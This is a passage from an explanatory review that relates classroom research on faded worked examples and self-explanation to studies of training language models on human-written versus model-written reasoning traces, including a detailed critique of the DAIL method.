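| 2 | step 3 | step 1 | steps 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | steps 2 and 3 | steps 1 and 2 | none |
| 4 | steps 1, 2 and 3 | steps 1, 2 and 3 | steps 1, 2 and 3 |

In the second problem, a learner given backward fading would see 3/5 and 2/4 and do the final multiplication. A learner given forward fading would work out 3/5 and then see the rest. Learners supply six of the twelve steps under every arrangement, so comparing them tests the order of the support rather than its amount.

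Renkl and colleagues first compared backward fading with example–problem pairs in two ninth-grade classes in the lowest track of the German school system. Both classes scored 24% on a pretest, then had a 45-minute lesson with the same teacher on the cost of running electrical devices. After each problem, the teacher showed the full solution so that students could correct their work. Two days later, the 20 students in the fading class scored 79.4% on near-transfer problems, compared with 62.2% for the 15 students in the other class. On far transfer the scores were 36.3% and 21.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

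A study with one class in each condition can't separate the effect of the lesson from other differences between the classes. The teacher was also one of the researchers and knew the expected result. The team therefore ran a laboratory experiment with 54 psychology students, randomly assigned to forward fading or to pairs. A computer presented probability problems one step at a time and revealed the correct step after each attempt. The fading group scored 53.9% on near transfer, against 43.8% for the pairs group, a significant difference after adjustment for prior knowledge. On far transfer the fading group scored lower, 38.7% against 43.4%, but the difference was not significant.

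The fading students also got more of their steps right while learning, 66% compared with 52%. When the researchers adjusted for this, the near-transfer advantage almost disappeared. They concluded that fading helps because it prevents errors, and that this may explain why it does less for far transfer, where learners need to understand the reasons for the steps.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary errors directly. Students who understand the material quickly will make fewer mistakes and also score higher on the test. The groups also had to supply different steps. In each set of four problems, students in the forward fading group supply the first step three times and the last step once, while students given pairs supply every step twice. If first steps are easier, as in the ball problem, some of the difference in errors comes from which steps each group had to supply.

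In 2002 Renkl, Atkinson and two colleagues compared backward and forward fading and found that backward fading worked better, possibly because the learner sees how a solution begins before having to finish one, whereas in forward fading the learner has to start from nothing. The best order may also depend on the problem. Renkl and colleagues had suggested removing the easiest step first, which requires knowing which step a particular learner finds easiest.

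In a later engineering experiment, Reisslein and colleagues found no advantage for backward fading over pairs of examples and problems. They suggest that the lesson may have removed steps too quickly for beginners. But students in all three groups got about 90% of their practice steps right, and beginners in the fading group did as well as the other beginners. If fading works by preventing errors, there were few to prevent in this lesson. Withdrawing support according to each learner's performance might avoid both problems. In the research on learning journals, students whose prompts were withdrawn this way did better than students who kept them throughout.

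### Explaining a step to oneself

Research from the late 1980s and 1990s found that students who explained the steps of a worked example to themselves learned more than others who read the same example. This could mean that stronger students explain more, so researchers tried prompting learners to explain the steps.

One method is to leave blanks in worked examples. In a 1999 experiment by Stark, students who tried to fill each blank before seeing the correct step explained the material to themselves better, and applied it better to new problems, than students who read complete examples. But an earlier study by Paas found no difference between complete and incomplete examples, so blanks alone may not reliably help.

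Atkinson, Renkl and Merrill (2003), in *Transitioning From Studying Examples to Solving Problems*, combined fading with prompts for learners to identify the principle behind each step shown. For the third step of the ball problem, a learner would have to recognise that the probability of two successive events is a product. Across two experiments, the combination had medium to large effects on both near and far transfer, without extra learning time. Fading alone had not reliably improved far transfer.

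The prompts asked learners to explain a correct step they had already been given, so the results don't show that learners should work without a solution. They also don't show that a learner's own explanation is better than a good one from a teacher. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers on examples that contain mistakes. Prompting learners to explain the mistakes and giving them explanations both improved learning more than offering no explanation, which supports explanation in general but not self-explanation in particular.

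### Applying the findings to models

The analogy with models is weak because cognitive load theory is based on human working memory. A person can lose track of earlier steps while reading new ones, but a language model can use all the text in its context window, which is far longer than most textbook solutions. In supervised fine-tuning, a redundant step should also do little harm if the model already assigns its wording a high probability. If detailed traces harm a strong model, unfamiliar wording is a more likely cause than overload. However, a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, and a large skipped step can require more than that.

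Training also differs from studying. A student given a blank tries to fill it and then sees the correct step, but a model trained on a trace that omits a step learns to omit it too. A closer equivalent to fading is to put part of a solution in the prompt, let the model finish it and reward a correct answer. Students in these experiments also worked through between four and eight problems, while models may train on thousands.

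With those limits in mind, the classroom research suggests three predictions about models. The best supported is that the value of detail depends on the learner's level, so detailed traces should help weak models more than strong ones, and may make strong ones worse. To test this, researchers would have to train weak and strong models on the same problems with more and less detailed solutions. They would also need to measure each model's level separately for different steps, because a model may do one step easily and fail at the next. A person's sense of which steps are easy is an unreliable guide to that level, because human and model difficulty agree only loosely on whole problems.

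Withdrawing support gradually should also work better than withdrawing it abruptly. One reason to expect this for models, unrelated to working memory, is that a partial solution during reinforcement learning can make some attempts succeed on problems from which the model would otherwise learn nothing. The student experiments suggest that the benefit will be small if the model already succeeds often and may not extend to problems with a different structure.

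The prediction with the least direct support is that learners learn more from steps they explain to themselves than from steps they are given. The nearest equivalent for models is the solution-guided trace, which a model writes for itself while it has the correct solution. Such traces might work better only because the model assigns higher probability to its own wording, and not because it explained the steps. Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the model's own traces with another model's traces that are equally detailed and to which the first model assigns the same probability.

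## Fifty solutions written by people and fifty written by a model

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model traces for the same 50 competition problems by fine-tuning the same student model on each set. Training on the model's traces gave a pass@1 of 19.29%, while no version of the human solutions gave more than 5.51%. Several follow-up tests in the paper narrow down the reasons for this gap. A later study of shorter solutions tests one possible reason, which is how closely the text resembles what the student would write.

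### The same problems, two kinds of author

The team, led by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, picked the problems at random from the Art of Problem Solving forums. Most were between the AIME, a short-answer American contest, and the USA Mathematical Olympiad in difficulty. One is to find all integer solutions of x² + 2y² = z². Students, professors and engineers who had once competed in mathematics volunteered to write the human solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced the model's traces by attempting each problem 512 times. The researchers kept one correct attempt per problem, aiming for a length of about 3,000 tokens.

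The student was Qwen2.5-32B, a base model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The test had 256 problems from two American contests in 2024 and 2025, and each model attempted every problem 64 times. Besides pass@1, the table gives a majority-vote score, which counts a problem as solved if the most common answer is right.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | Average tokens | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
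|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions, version 1 | 50 | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human solutions, version 2 | 50 | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human solutions, version 3 | 50 | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human solutions, version 4 | 50 | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| Version 4, edited by a model following instructions | 50 | 2,591 | 7.82% | 17.97% |
| Version 4, edited by a model that also saw examples | 50 | 1,367 | 10.03% | 15.62% |
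| Solutions by a non-reasoning model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.26% | 14.84% |
| QwQ's traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| *No training: 20 QwQ traces in the prompt* | – | – | 5.38% | 13.28% |
| *No training: Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct* | – | – | 11.72% | 16.14% |

The last row shows a larger model that specialises in mathematics but doesn't write long exploratory traces. Twenty of QwQ's traces were enough for the student to overtake it, with a pass@1 of 17.10%. After training on human solutions, the student did about as well as it had without training when given 20 QwQ traces in its prompt. Du and colleagues give no score for the untrained student without those examples, so their results show that the human solutions didn't help, but not that they did harm.

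The human solutions look somewhat better under majority voting. After training on version 1, the student's most common answer was right on 39 of the 256 problems, compared with 86 after training on QwQ's traces. The 39 is close to the larger model's total, although only one in 18 of the student's attempts was correct.

### Three revisions that did not help

For version 1, the researchers asked the volunteers to write down their thinking in great detail and not to imitate reasoning models. The solutions often explained more than a textbook would. Version 2 divided each solution into phases under shared headings, such as one restating the problem and one beginning "But wait..." to mark an obstacle. Version 3 added a section on special cases, because teachers often have students try a much simpler form of a problem first.

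For version 4, the volunteers reordered their steps to follow a path of discovery. People usually write a solution after they have found it, so a conclusion may come before the steps that led to it. A model may first derive that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then that the triangle is equilateral. The researchers have published all four versions as the dataset Nemotron-Math-HumanReasoning.

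None of the revisions had a higher pass@1 than version 1. Du and colleagues report one score per version, so the differences of about a point between versions may be noise, but all four scores are far below QwQ's.

Having a model edit the human solutions closed part of the gap. The editor was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a relative of the student that follows instructions but doesn't write long exploratory traces. When it was told to keep the text and insert moments of doubt and checking, the student's pass@1 rose from 4.47% to 7.82%, which is 23% of the distance to QwQ's score. When it was also given 20 examples, pass@1 rose to 10.03%, or 38% of the distance. The second set of edits cut the solutions to less than half their length, despite the instruction to keep the original content, so the gain could come from more uniform wording, less repetition or text to which the student assigned higher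 probability.

### Wrong answers, missing phrases and easy problems

Du and colleagues then varied one feature of QwQ's traces at a time, keeping 50 examples in each set.

| Change to QwQ's traces | Pass@1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Only traces with wrong final answers | 21.21% | 33.59% |
| Ten common phrases such as "but wait" removed | 18.70% | 33.20% |
| Only problems that QwQ usually solves | 21.20% | 31.64% |
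| Only problems that QwQ rarely solves | 19.38% | 35.94% |
| Ten problems with five traces each | 21.19% | 33.20% |
| Shorter traces (2,421 tokens on average) | 19.67% | 26.95% |
| Longer traces (7,898 tokens on average) | 22.25% | 37.11% |

Traces with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so QwQ's advantage didn't depend on reaching the right answer. It didn't depend on phrases like "but wait" either, which may be why adding them as headings in version 2 didn't help. Length can't explain the gap, because the shorter QwQ traces were shorter than any of the unedited human versions and still gave 19.67%. Longer traces helped a little, especially in the majority vote.

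Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, found much the same with 4,618 traces, so these results are not just due to small samples. They trained the instruction-following version of the same student on QwQ's traces and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics tests. It scored 56.7% before training and 66.3% after training on correct traces. Training on traces with wrong answers gave 63.1%, and removing every sentence with a reasoning phrase gave 63.0%. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones often made the arithmetic nonsensical, but the student still scored 62.0%. Its accuracy collapsed, to 2.7%, only when every digit was random.

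Problem difficulty also made little difference in the experiment by Du and colleagues. This counts against the simple view that, because people and models find different problems hard, a student model needs traces for the problems that models find hard. The human and model traces covered the same 50 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain the gap between the two sets.

However, the test provides little evidence about individual steps, which may be too large for the student even in an easy problem. Du and colleagues also measured difficulty by how often QwQ solved each problem, rather than how often the student or people did, and used only ten problems at each level. None of the three revisions was designed to find and fill in skipped steps, a repair that other researchers have tried on olympiad solutions.

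### Why the human solutions did worse

Du and colleagues suggest that the human solutions varied too much in style because several people wrote them. A student might need more than 50 such examples to learn a common pattern. The benefit of model editing fits this explanation, but the shared headings in version 2 made the solutions more alike in structure without improving the result. Training on 50 solutions by a single person would be a better test.

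They also point out that people reconstructed the solutions after they knew how the problems came out. Version 4 was meant to correct for this and barely changed the score, but a volunteer who reorders a finished solution may still leave out most of the failed attempts. Experiments that remove the search from model traces give this explanation more support. Li and colleagues deleted all the exploratory steps from QwQ's traces and kept only the final write-up, which still explained the solution step by step. The student's accuracy fell to 49.5%, below its 56.7% before training.

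Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Molecular Structure of Thought*, found a similar loss from training on summarised traces. Over six mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.6% before training, 46.3% after training on 20,000 of QwQ's traces and 36.8% after training on summaries. They also measured how much uncertainty changed from step to step. The change was less than 0.1 in 81.3% of cases in human solutions, and more than 0.1 in 76.1% of cases in traces by DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. People writing up a settled argument might well produce the more even pattern, but the comparison doesn't show that evenness makes a solution worse for training.

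Lack of exploration can't fully explain why the human solutions did worse than QwQ's traces. The non-reasoning model's solutions also contained little real exploration, yet training on them gave a pass@1 of 12.26%, more than twice that of any unedited human version. They may have done better than the human solutions because they were uniform in style and came from a model closely related to the student. QwQ's traces may have done better still because they included exploration. But the non-reasoning model's training set had 50 times as many examples as the human one, so its advantage over the human solutions may partly reflect the extra data.

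The training settings may also have favoured QwQ. Du and colleagues chose them by training on QwQ's traces and scoring the results on the test problems, then used the same settings for the human solutions. One setting, the learning rate, controls how far each update moves the model. Training on QwQ's traces gave only 6.52% with a rate ten times higher and 8.53% with a rate ten times lower. Both scores are close to those for the human solutions, so a different learning rate might have improved the human results considerably.

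The small sample is a weaker objection, since 50 of QwQ's traces were enough, even when they covered only ten problems. The sample size would matter if human solutions vary more and the student therefore needs more of them.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-32B had already been trained on a lot of model-written reasoning, so fifty traces could bring out a familiar way of writing, which human solutions would not. Chen and colleagues offer some evidence against this. A different student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, also gained less from human solutions than from R1's traces. Llama 3.1 came out before the first public reasoning models, so it is unlikely to have been trained on traces like R1's, though it may have been trained on other model-written text. However, their main experiments used 20,000 model traces, so they don't show that a student without earlier exposure could learn from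 50. If the smaller Qwen2.5 models were trained on similar text, familiarity would not be sufficient, because the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained little from QwQ's traces.

### Wrong answers from a model against right answers from people

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using ordinary short solutions, so the model's traces had no advantage from long searches. The main teacher, Gemma-2-27B-IT, wrote 64 solutions to each training problem. Where possible, the researchers kept two solutions per problem, one with a correct final answer and one with a wrong one. They then fine-tuned small base models on the solutions with correct answers, on those with wrong answers, or on the human solutions that came with the problems.

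They tested the students on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and MBPP (short Python programming tasks). In some experiments they also had a model paraphrase the human solutions. The table gives each student's best accuracy during training, in per cent.

| Test and student | Human | Model, wrong answers | Model, right answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
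| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 | – |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 | – |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 | – |
| MBPP, Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

Training on wrong solutions from the model gave better results than training on correct human ones in every row except the two for Qwen on mathematics. Qwen already solved 53% of the MATH problems and 69% of the GSM8K problems before training, so it had less room to improve. After training on human solutions, Gemma-2-2B scored 17% on MATH and Llama scored 19%, the same as they had scored before training when given four worked examples in the prompt.

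On MATH, wrong model solutions have only a small advantage over human solutions as training data. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B five times on each set and got average scores of 16.2% with human solutions, 18.3% with wrong model solutions and 22.3% with correct model solutions. The order was the same under nearly all the combinations of learning rate and batch size they tried, so badly chosen settings are a less likely explanation here than in the 50-problem experiment. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the lower score with human solutions, because there were about 7,500 of them and only 6,076 wrong model solutions.

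Llama's result on MATH is less certain. Its best score was higher with the wrong solutions than with the human ones, but its average score during training was lower, at 15% compared with 17%. Picking the best score on the test problems can favour a training set whose results fluctuate more.

### How wrong the wrong solutions were

A solution with a wrong answer may contain mostly sound reasoning. One problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The teacher's "wrong" solution correctly separated the cases with both mathematics courses, only Algebra and only Geometry, but it counted six ways, instead of three, to choose two of the three remaining courses, and got 15. Its "right" solution counted the same selection of courses three times and missed the others,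 but 3 + 3 + 3 happens to give the correct answer, 9.

Chandra and colleagues read ten of this teacher's solutions with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed. The final answer was therefore a poor guide to whether a trace was valid, much as in the iGSM experiments.

To find out how much error a student model can tolerate in its training data, the researchers asked the teacher for solutions that were wrong at every step. In one, about how many lemons are needed for four gallons of lemonade, the teacher multiplied by the square root of the number of lemons and got 9.26 instead of 3. The researchers then trained Gemma-2-2B on mixtures of these solutions and ones that reached the correct answer. It scored 23% on MATH with no deliberately flawed solutions, 18% when a quarter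 were flawed, 14% when half were, and 8% when all were.

Correctness mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for a target number made from three or four given numbers. This task has no human solutions to compare. Solutions with right answers gave accuracies of 34% to 38%, while those with wrong answers gave only 16% to 21%. One wrong operation usually spoils the result, so a model may learn less from a failed attempt.

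### Rewriting human solutions in a model's style

Chandra and colleagues think that the model's solutions worked better partly because they were closer to what the students would write. When training began, Gemma-2-2B's average loss was 0.86 on the human MATH solutions and 0.57 to 0.58 on the model's. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT rewrite the human solutions in its own words, following the same logical steps. The rewording should have made little difference if skipped steps were the only problem.

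The paraphrases improved accuracy in every case shown in the table, and for Gemma-2-9B they did better than the teacher's own correct solutions. On the programming tasks, the researchers told the model to preserve the exact logic of the code, yet Qwen's accuracy rose from 28% to 46%. Such a large gain with no change in logic suggests that the original code's style or formatting had limited the student's accuracy.

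However, the rewriting barely changed how probable the text was. Perplexity, which falls as text becomes more predictable to a model, dropped only from 3.996 to 3.873 on the mathematics solutions. Some of the improvement may come from learning to present an answer properly. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, the paraphrase adds a last line that states the final answer in the form the test prompt requests.

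Closeness to the student is also not enough to make a trace useful. The completely flawed solutions had a starting loss of 0.59, about the same as the correct ones, but gave the worst results.

When all the teachers are competent, too, the most predictable traces are not always the best to train on. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five student models on traces from 11 reasoning models. One student, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 47.6% accuracy after training on the traces with the lowest average surprisal (the loss per token). It reached 52.0% after training on slightly less predictable traces from another teacher, and 42.7% with the least predictable of the six sets they compare.

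Yang and colleagues therefore propose a measure that also uses each token's rank, meaning its place in the student's list of candidates for the next token:

$$\text{rank-surprisal ratio} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

A lower ratio of rank to surprisal is better. A token with probability 0.9 has rank 1 and a surprisal of about 0.1, so its ratio is about 9.5. A student's second choice with probability 0.1 has a ratio of about 0.9, while a token with probability 0.001 and rank 100 has a ratio of about 14. The measure therefore favours text that the student is unlikely to write but still ranks near the top of its options. Across the five students, the rank correlation between this measure and accuracy after training averaged 0.86 in absolute value. All 11 teachers were models, so researchers would still have to check whether the measure can identify useful human solutions.

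## Olympiad solutions that leave out steps the model needs

A model that can see an expert's solution can fill in the missing steps and then train on its own version. *Didactic to Constructive* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026, preprint) introduces a method based on this idea, Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL). With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, DAIL increased the number of hard competition problems that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, and the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from the filled-in steps.

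### What experts leave out

Mendes and colleagues argue that expert solutions work poorly as training text because they skip steps and contain no wrong turns, backtracking or corrections. A model that already reasons at length would learn from such text to cut its own reasoning short.

Their example is a geometry solution that treats angle AOM as acute without proving it. They don't name the problem, but the angle and the omission match a solution on Art of Problem Solving's *1983 AIME Problems/Problem 15*. The circle in that problem has centre O and radius 5, and M is the midpoint of a chord of length 6. The solution finds that the cosine of AOM is 3/5, calls the angle "clearly acute" and concludes that its tangent is 4/3. One line would fill the gap, because a positive cosine means the angle is less than 90 degrees. In the expanded version, the model writes out why the angle is acute.

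If this is the right problem, the omission is tiny, and a model that could follow the rest of the solution would probably manage without the missing step. The example shows what a skipped step looks like, but not that skipped steps make training less effective. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tests that more directly by deleting steps from the solutions in an existing training set. Models trained on the version with the most steps deleted lost up to 27.83% in accuracy and learned more slowly.

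The same researchers then trained a model to find and fill gaps, and ran it on other training sets. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.87% on six mathematics tests after training on the original solutions in NuminaMath, a collection of about 859,000 solutions, and 49.74% after training on the filled-in versions. For a small Qwen model, filling the detected gaps added 3.39 points, while inserting steps at random places added only 0.64. Models skip steps too, since filling gaps also helped when a 72-billion-parameter model had written the solutions.

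However, one result makes differences of this size look unreliable. Only 1.9% of the steps inserted into NuminaMath were checks or summaries at the end of a solution, yet leaving them out lowered the small Qwen model's score by 3.04 points, almost the whole gain from filling gaps. Such a small share of the steps is unlikely to matter that much, so variation between training runs may be nearly as large as the gain.

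### The student writes its own version

DAIL uses the same model in two roles. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student whose prompt also contains the expert's solution, with instructions to solve the problem as if for the first time, derive everything from scratch and never mention the solution.

Letting the teacher write the whole trace was enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. It worked less well for the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, whose traces often cited the reference solution despite the instructions and contained fewer self-corrections. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports similar leaks from a teacher whose prompt contained a private diagram of the reasoning. Some of that teacher's continuations explicitly mentioned the diagram.

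Mendes and colleagues therefore had both copies of Qwen3 write each trace together, in what they call a mixed rollout.

1. The student proposes the next token, given the problem and the trace so far.
2. The teacher computes its own probability for that token.
3. If that probability is at least 0.8, the token stays.
4. If it is lower, the teacher draws a token from its own distribution instead.

The table follows four tokens after the words "The cosine of AOM is 3/5,". The numbers are invented.

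| Student proposes | Teacher's probability for that token | Outcome | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.30 | Teacher draws a replacement | which |
| is | 0.92 | Token stays | is |
| less | 0.04 | Teacher draws a replacement | positive |
| , | 0.88 | Token stays | , |

The trace now reads "The cosine of AOM is 3/5, which is positive," and the next step can be that the angle is acute. Without that change, the student might have gone straight from "so" to the tangent.

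The researchers wanted to preserve the student's way of reasoning and use the teacher only where necessary, but the rule, as they describe it, gives the student little influence. At each position, the teacher can give only one token a probability of 0.8 or more, so the student's proposal survives only if the teacher would very probably have written the same token anyway. Suppose the teacher gives "is" a probability of 0.85 and the student gives it 0.6. The trace then contains "is" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.94. Mixing can remove some of the teacher's less likely choices, such as a stray mention of the solution, but it can't insert a word to which the teacher gives a low probability.

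They chose the threshold by trying 15 values on the training problems. Thresholds of 0.99 and above gave more correct traces, but these read much like the teacher's own and often cited the solution. At a threshold of 0.8, mixed rollouts improved Qwen3's results and slightly worsened Qwen2.5's, compared with traces written by the teacher alone.

The two models also trained on very different amounts of text. Qwen2.5's expanded traces were on average four times as long as the human solutions. Qwen3's traces stopped after 256 tokens, because full ones could run to tens of thousands. Few olympiad proofs fit into 256 tokens, so Qwen3 mostly learned how to begin a proof. Its gains are therefore little evidence of the value of filling in every step.

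### Derivations forced towards a known result

Like STaR's retry, expansion can produce bad arguments made to fit a known result. In one trace, the model derived a number with an irrational part, ignored that part and arrived at the correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning would give that step the same weight as a sound one.

As a remedy, Mendes and colleagues add another frozen copy of the model, the negative reference. A program extracts the numbers from the expert's solution and, for proofs, simple expressions such as *n* + 1. The negative reference sees these intermediate results, plus the final answer if there is one, but none of the reasoning that connects them. It is therefore inclined to jump from one result to the next. Training moves the student towards the teacher and away from the negative reference by minimising this loss, averaged over the traces:

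$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{teacher}}\big) - \gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_\theta \,\|\, M_{\mathrm{negative}}\big) \Big]$$

Here *r* is the expanded trace, and each *M* is one copy's probability distribution over the next token at position *t*. The divergence D_KL(P ‖ Q), the sum of P log(P/Q) over all tokens, is zero when P and Q are identical and grows when P assigns high probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. The researchers set γ, the weight of the second term, to 0.1.

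Suppose the next token can only be "because", which begins a justification, or "so", which skips it. Suppose also that the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, while the negative reference gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Without the second term, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, at 0.5 each. With the second term, it is lowest when the student gives "because" a probability of about 0.56. The effect is small, and it disappears where the teacher and the negative reference give the same probabilities, so the student still learns a bad leap if both are equally likely to make it.

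Results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, fall in the expected order. The untrained Qwen2.5 solved 41 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Training towards the teacher alone raised this to 44. Adding the negative reference raised it to 46, so the contrast itself accounts for two extra problems in this one comparison. Training towards the negative reference reduced the score to 38.1%.

A later study, *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (Baumann, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026), gives the general idea more support. It used a loss of the same form with equal weights on both terms. The positive teacher was given a correct solution and the negative teacher a failed attempt, and both scored text that the student had written by itself. On hard mathematics problems, training towards the positive teacher alone raised accuracy on the training problems but not on new ones, while the contrastive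 loss raised accuracy on both. On a word-grouping puzzle, though, the positive teacher alone improved both.

Baumann and colleagues explain the benefit differently. Any solution in the prompt, right or wrong, makes a model write more briefly and express less doubt, and subtracting one teacher's signal from the other's largely cancels this change in style. The same could happen in DAIL, since its negative reference is also given results in advance, but that reference has a weight of 0.1 and would cancel only a little of the change.

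### More problems solved, but not more often

The method's first training set had 417 problems from the AIME contests of 1985 to 2023, all of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The solutions came from the Art of Problem Solving wiki. When a problem had several solutions, the teacher saw them all, so one author's explanation could fill a gap left by another. The second set, for Qwen3, had 669 olympiad proofs from the website of Evan Chen, a coach of the American olympiad team. Proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so standard reinforcement learning can't use them.

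Each cell in the table gives Qwen2.5's pass@1 and then its pass@128, in per cent. The reinforcement learning runs used the method that compares attempts within a group.

| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 (60 problems) | BeyondAIME (100) | IMO-AnswerBench (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 / 51.7 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 6.8 / 33.5 |
| DAIL | 8.8 / 63.3 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 6.4 / 37.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, same 417 problems | 9.0 / 53.3 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 7.7 / 32.8 |
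| The same, followed by training with hints | 11.0 / 46.7 | 3.3 / 36.0 | 8.0 / 30.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, over 40,000 other problems | 12.0 / 41.7 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 7.7 / 27.8 |

DAIL has the best pass@128 on every test and overtakes the untrained model within eight attempts. With a single attempt, it does slightly worse than the untrained model on two tests and slightly better on the third. Reinforcement learning on the large problem set makes single attempts more accurate, but the model solves far fewer problems in 128 attempts.

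In their conference abstract, Mendes and colleagues claim gains of up to 31% in pass@128 across both models. Qwen2.5's largest gain in the table is from 51.7% to 63.3%, or 11.6 percentage points (22% of the starting score). When it was trained on a puzzle about rot spreading through a grid of oranges, its pass@128 rose from 74% to 92%, or 18 points (24% of the starting score). Both gains are below 31%, so that figure presumably comes from Qwen3.

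Each model made exactly 128 attempts per problem, so the gains amount to 7, 5 and 17 extra problems on the three tests. A lucky guess counts as a success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses would include the right one about 12% of the time. A model that spreads its guesses more widely will have more lucky successes. Guessing explains less of the gain on BeyondAIME, where the answers can be any whole number.

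*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a critical review of related methods, gives other reasons for caution about such tests: a year's AIME has only thirty questions, some models complete half of the 2024 problem statements from memory, and even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models. Similar gains on three tests make chance a less likely explanation here, and removing 15 IMO-AnswerBench problems that overlapped with the training set made little difference.

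Results outside the Qwen family are mixed. A Llama model already trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces improved from 45% to 57% pass@128 on BeyondAIME. The ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stayed at 24%, and its single-attempt accuracy fell from 0.64% to 0.47%. Smaller reasoning models improved modestly.

This is the reverse of what the classroom research predicts, if detailed explanations should help weaker learners most. However, the quality of a classroom explanation doesn't depend on who reads it, whereas a model using DAIL writes its own explanations, so the weakest models may get the worst ones. Testing the prediction properly would require giving strong and weak models the same expanded solutions.

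For an overseer without an answer key, pass@128 matters only if they can recognise a correct attempt among the failures, and the proportion of failures would be about the same as before training.

### Methods that mastered only their training problems

Qwen2.5 did worse on new problems after fine-tuning directly on the expert solutions than it did before. It also did worse after training with STaR's retry, in which the model is given the correct answer and tries again to write the reasoning. On problems this hard, the model often can't produce a valid argument even when it has the answer.

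On the 417 training problems, though, ordinary fine-tuning scored highest, both with the experts' solutions and with the student's own expanded traces, but in both cases performance on new problems got worse. Reinforcement learning also did well on the training problems. DAIL scored lower on those problems and higher on new ones, so a developer who judged the methods by their training scores would have wrongly chosen fine-tuning.

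Mendes and colleagues attribute the high reinforcement learning scores to overfitting on rare successes. The filter keeps problems that the model fails in all 32 attempts, but a problem it solves 1% of the time has a 72% chance of passing. That problem then has an 80% chance of being solved at least once in the 160 attempts made over five rounds of training. Training reinforces whatever the model wrote in the successful attempt, even if the reasoning was unsound.

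Hints didn't solve the problem. After the first five rounds, the researchers continued for five more with a published method that offers a high-level hint when every attempt fails. Pass@128 fell below the untrained model's level on all three tests, although pass@1 rose on two of them. The researchers suspect that the model came to depend on hints, since most training problems were hard enough to trigger them. That is plausible, but the table has no run with five more rounds and no hints, so longer reinforcement learning alone might have reduced pass@128. Methods that withdraw hints gradually may behave differently.

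### Shorter reasoning and other subjects

To measure efficiency, the researchers cut off Qwen3's reasoning after a set number of tokens, from 512 to 4,096, and allowed up to 2,048 more for the answer. After DAIL, Qwen3 matched its original accuracy with a quarter to half as many reasoning tokens. The conference abstract claims only that the method doubles efficiency.

All these limits cut off the model's reasoning well before it would normally end. Qwen3 had trained on the first 256 tokens of each trace, so it may have learned to start useful work sooner rather than to finish in fewer tokens. Under the shortest limit, the answer could be four times as long as the reasoning before it, so the model could keep working on the problem there. The experiment shows that DAIL helps when reasoning is cut short, but it doesn't show that a full trace would be shorter.

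The benefit mostly disappears outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, single-attempt accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.0 percentage points, or two questions at most. Pass@128 rose by 1.4 to 3.1 points for Qwen3 and fell by 1.6 for Qwen2.5, but these figures mean little because each question has four options, and a model guessing at random would almost certainly choose the right one at least once in 128 attempts. The table shows that training on mathematics did little harm elsewhere.

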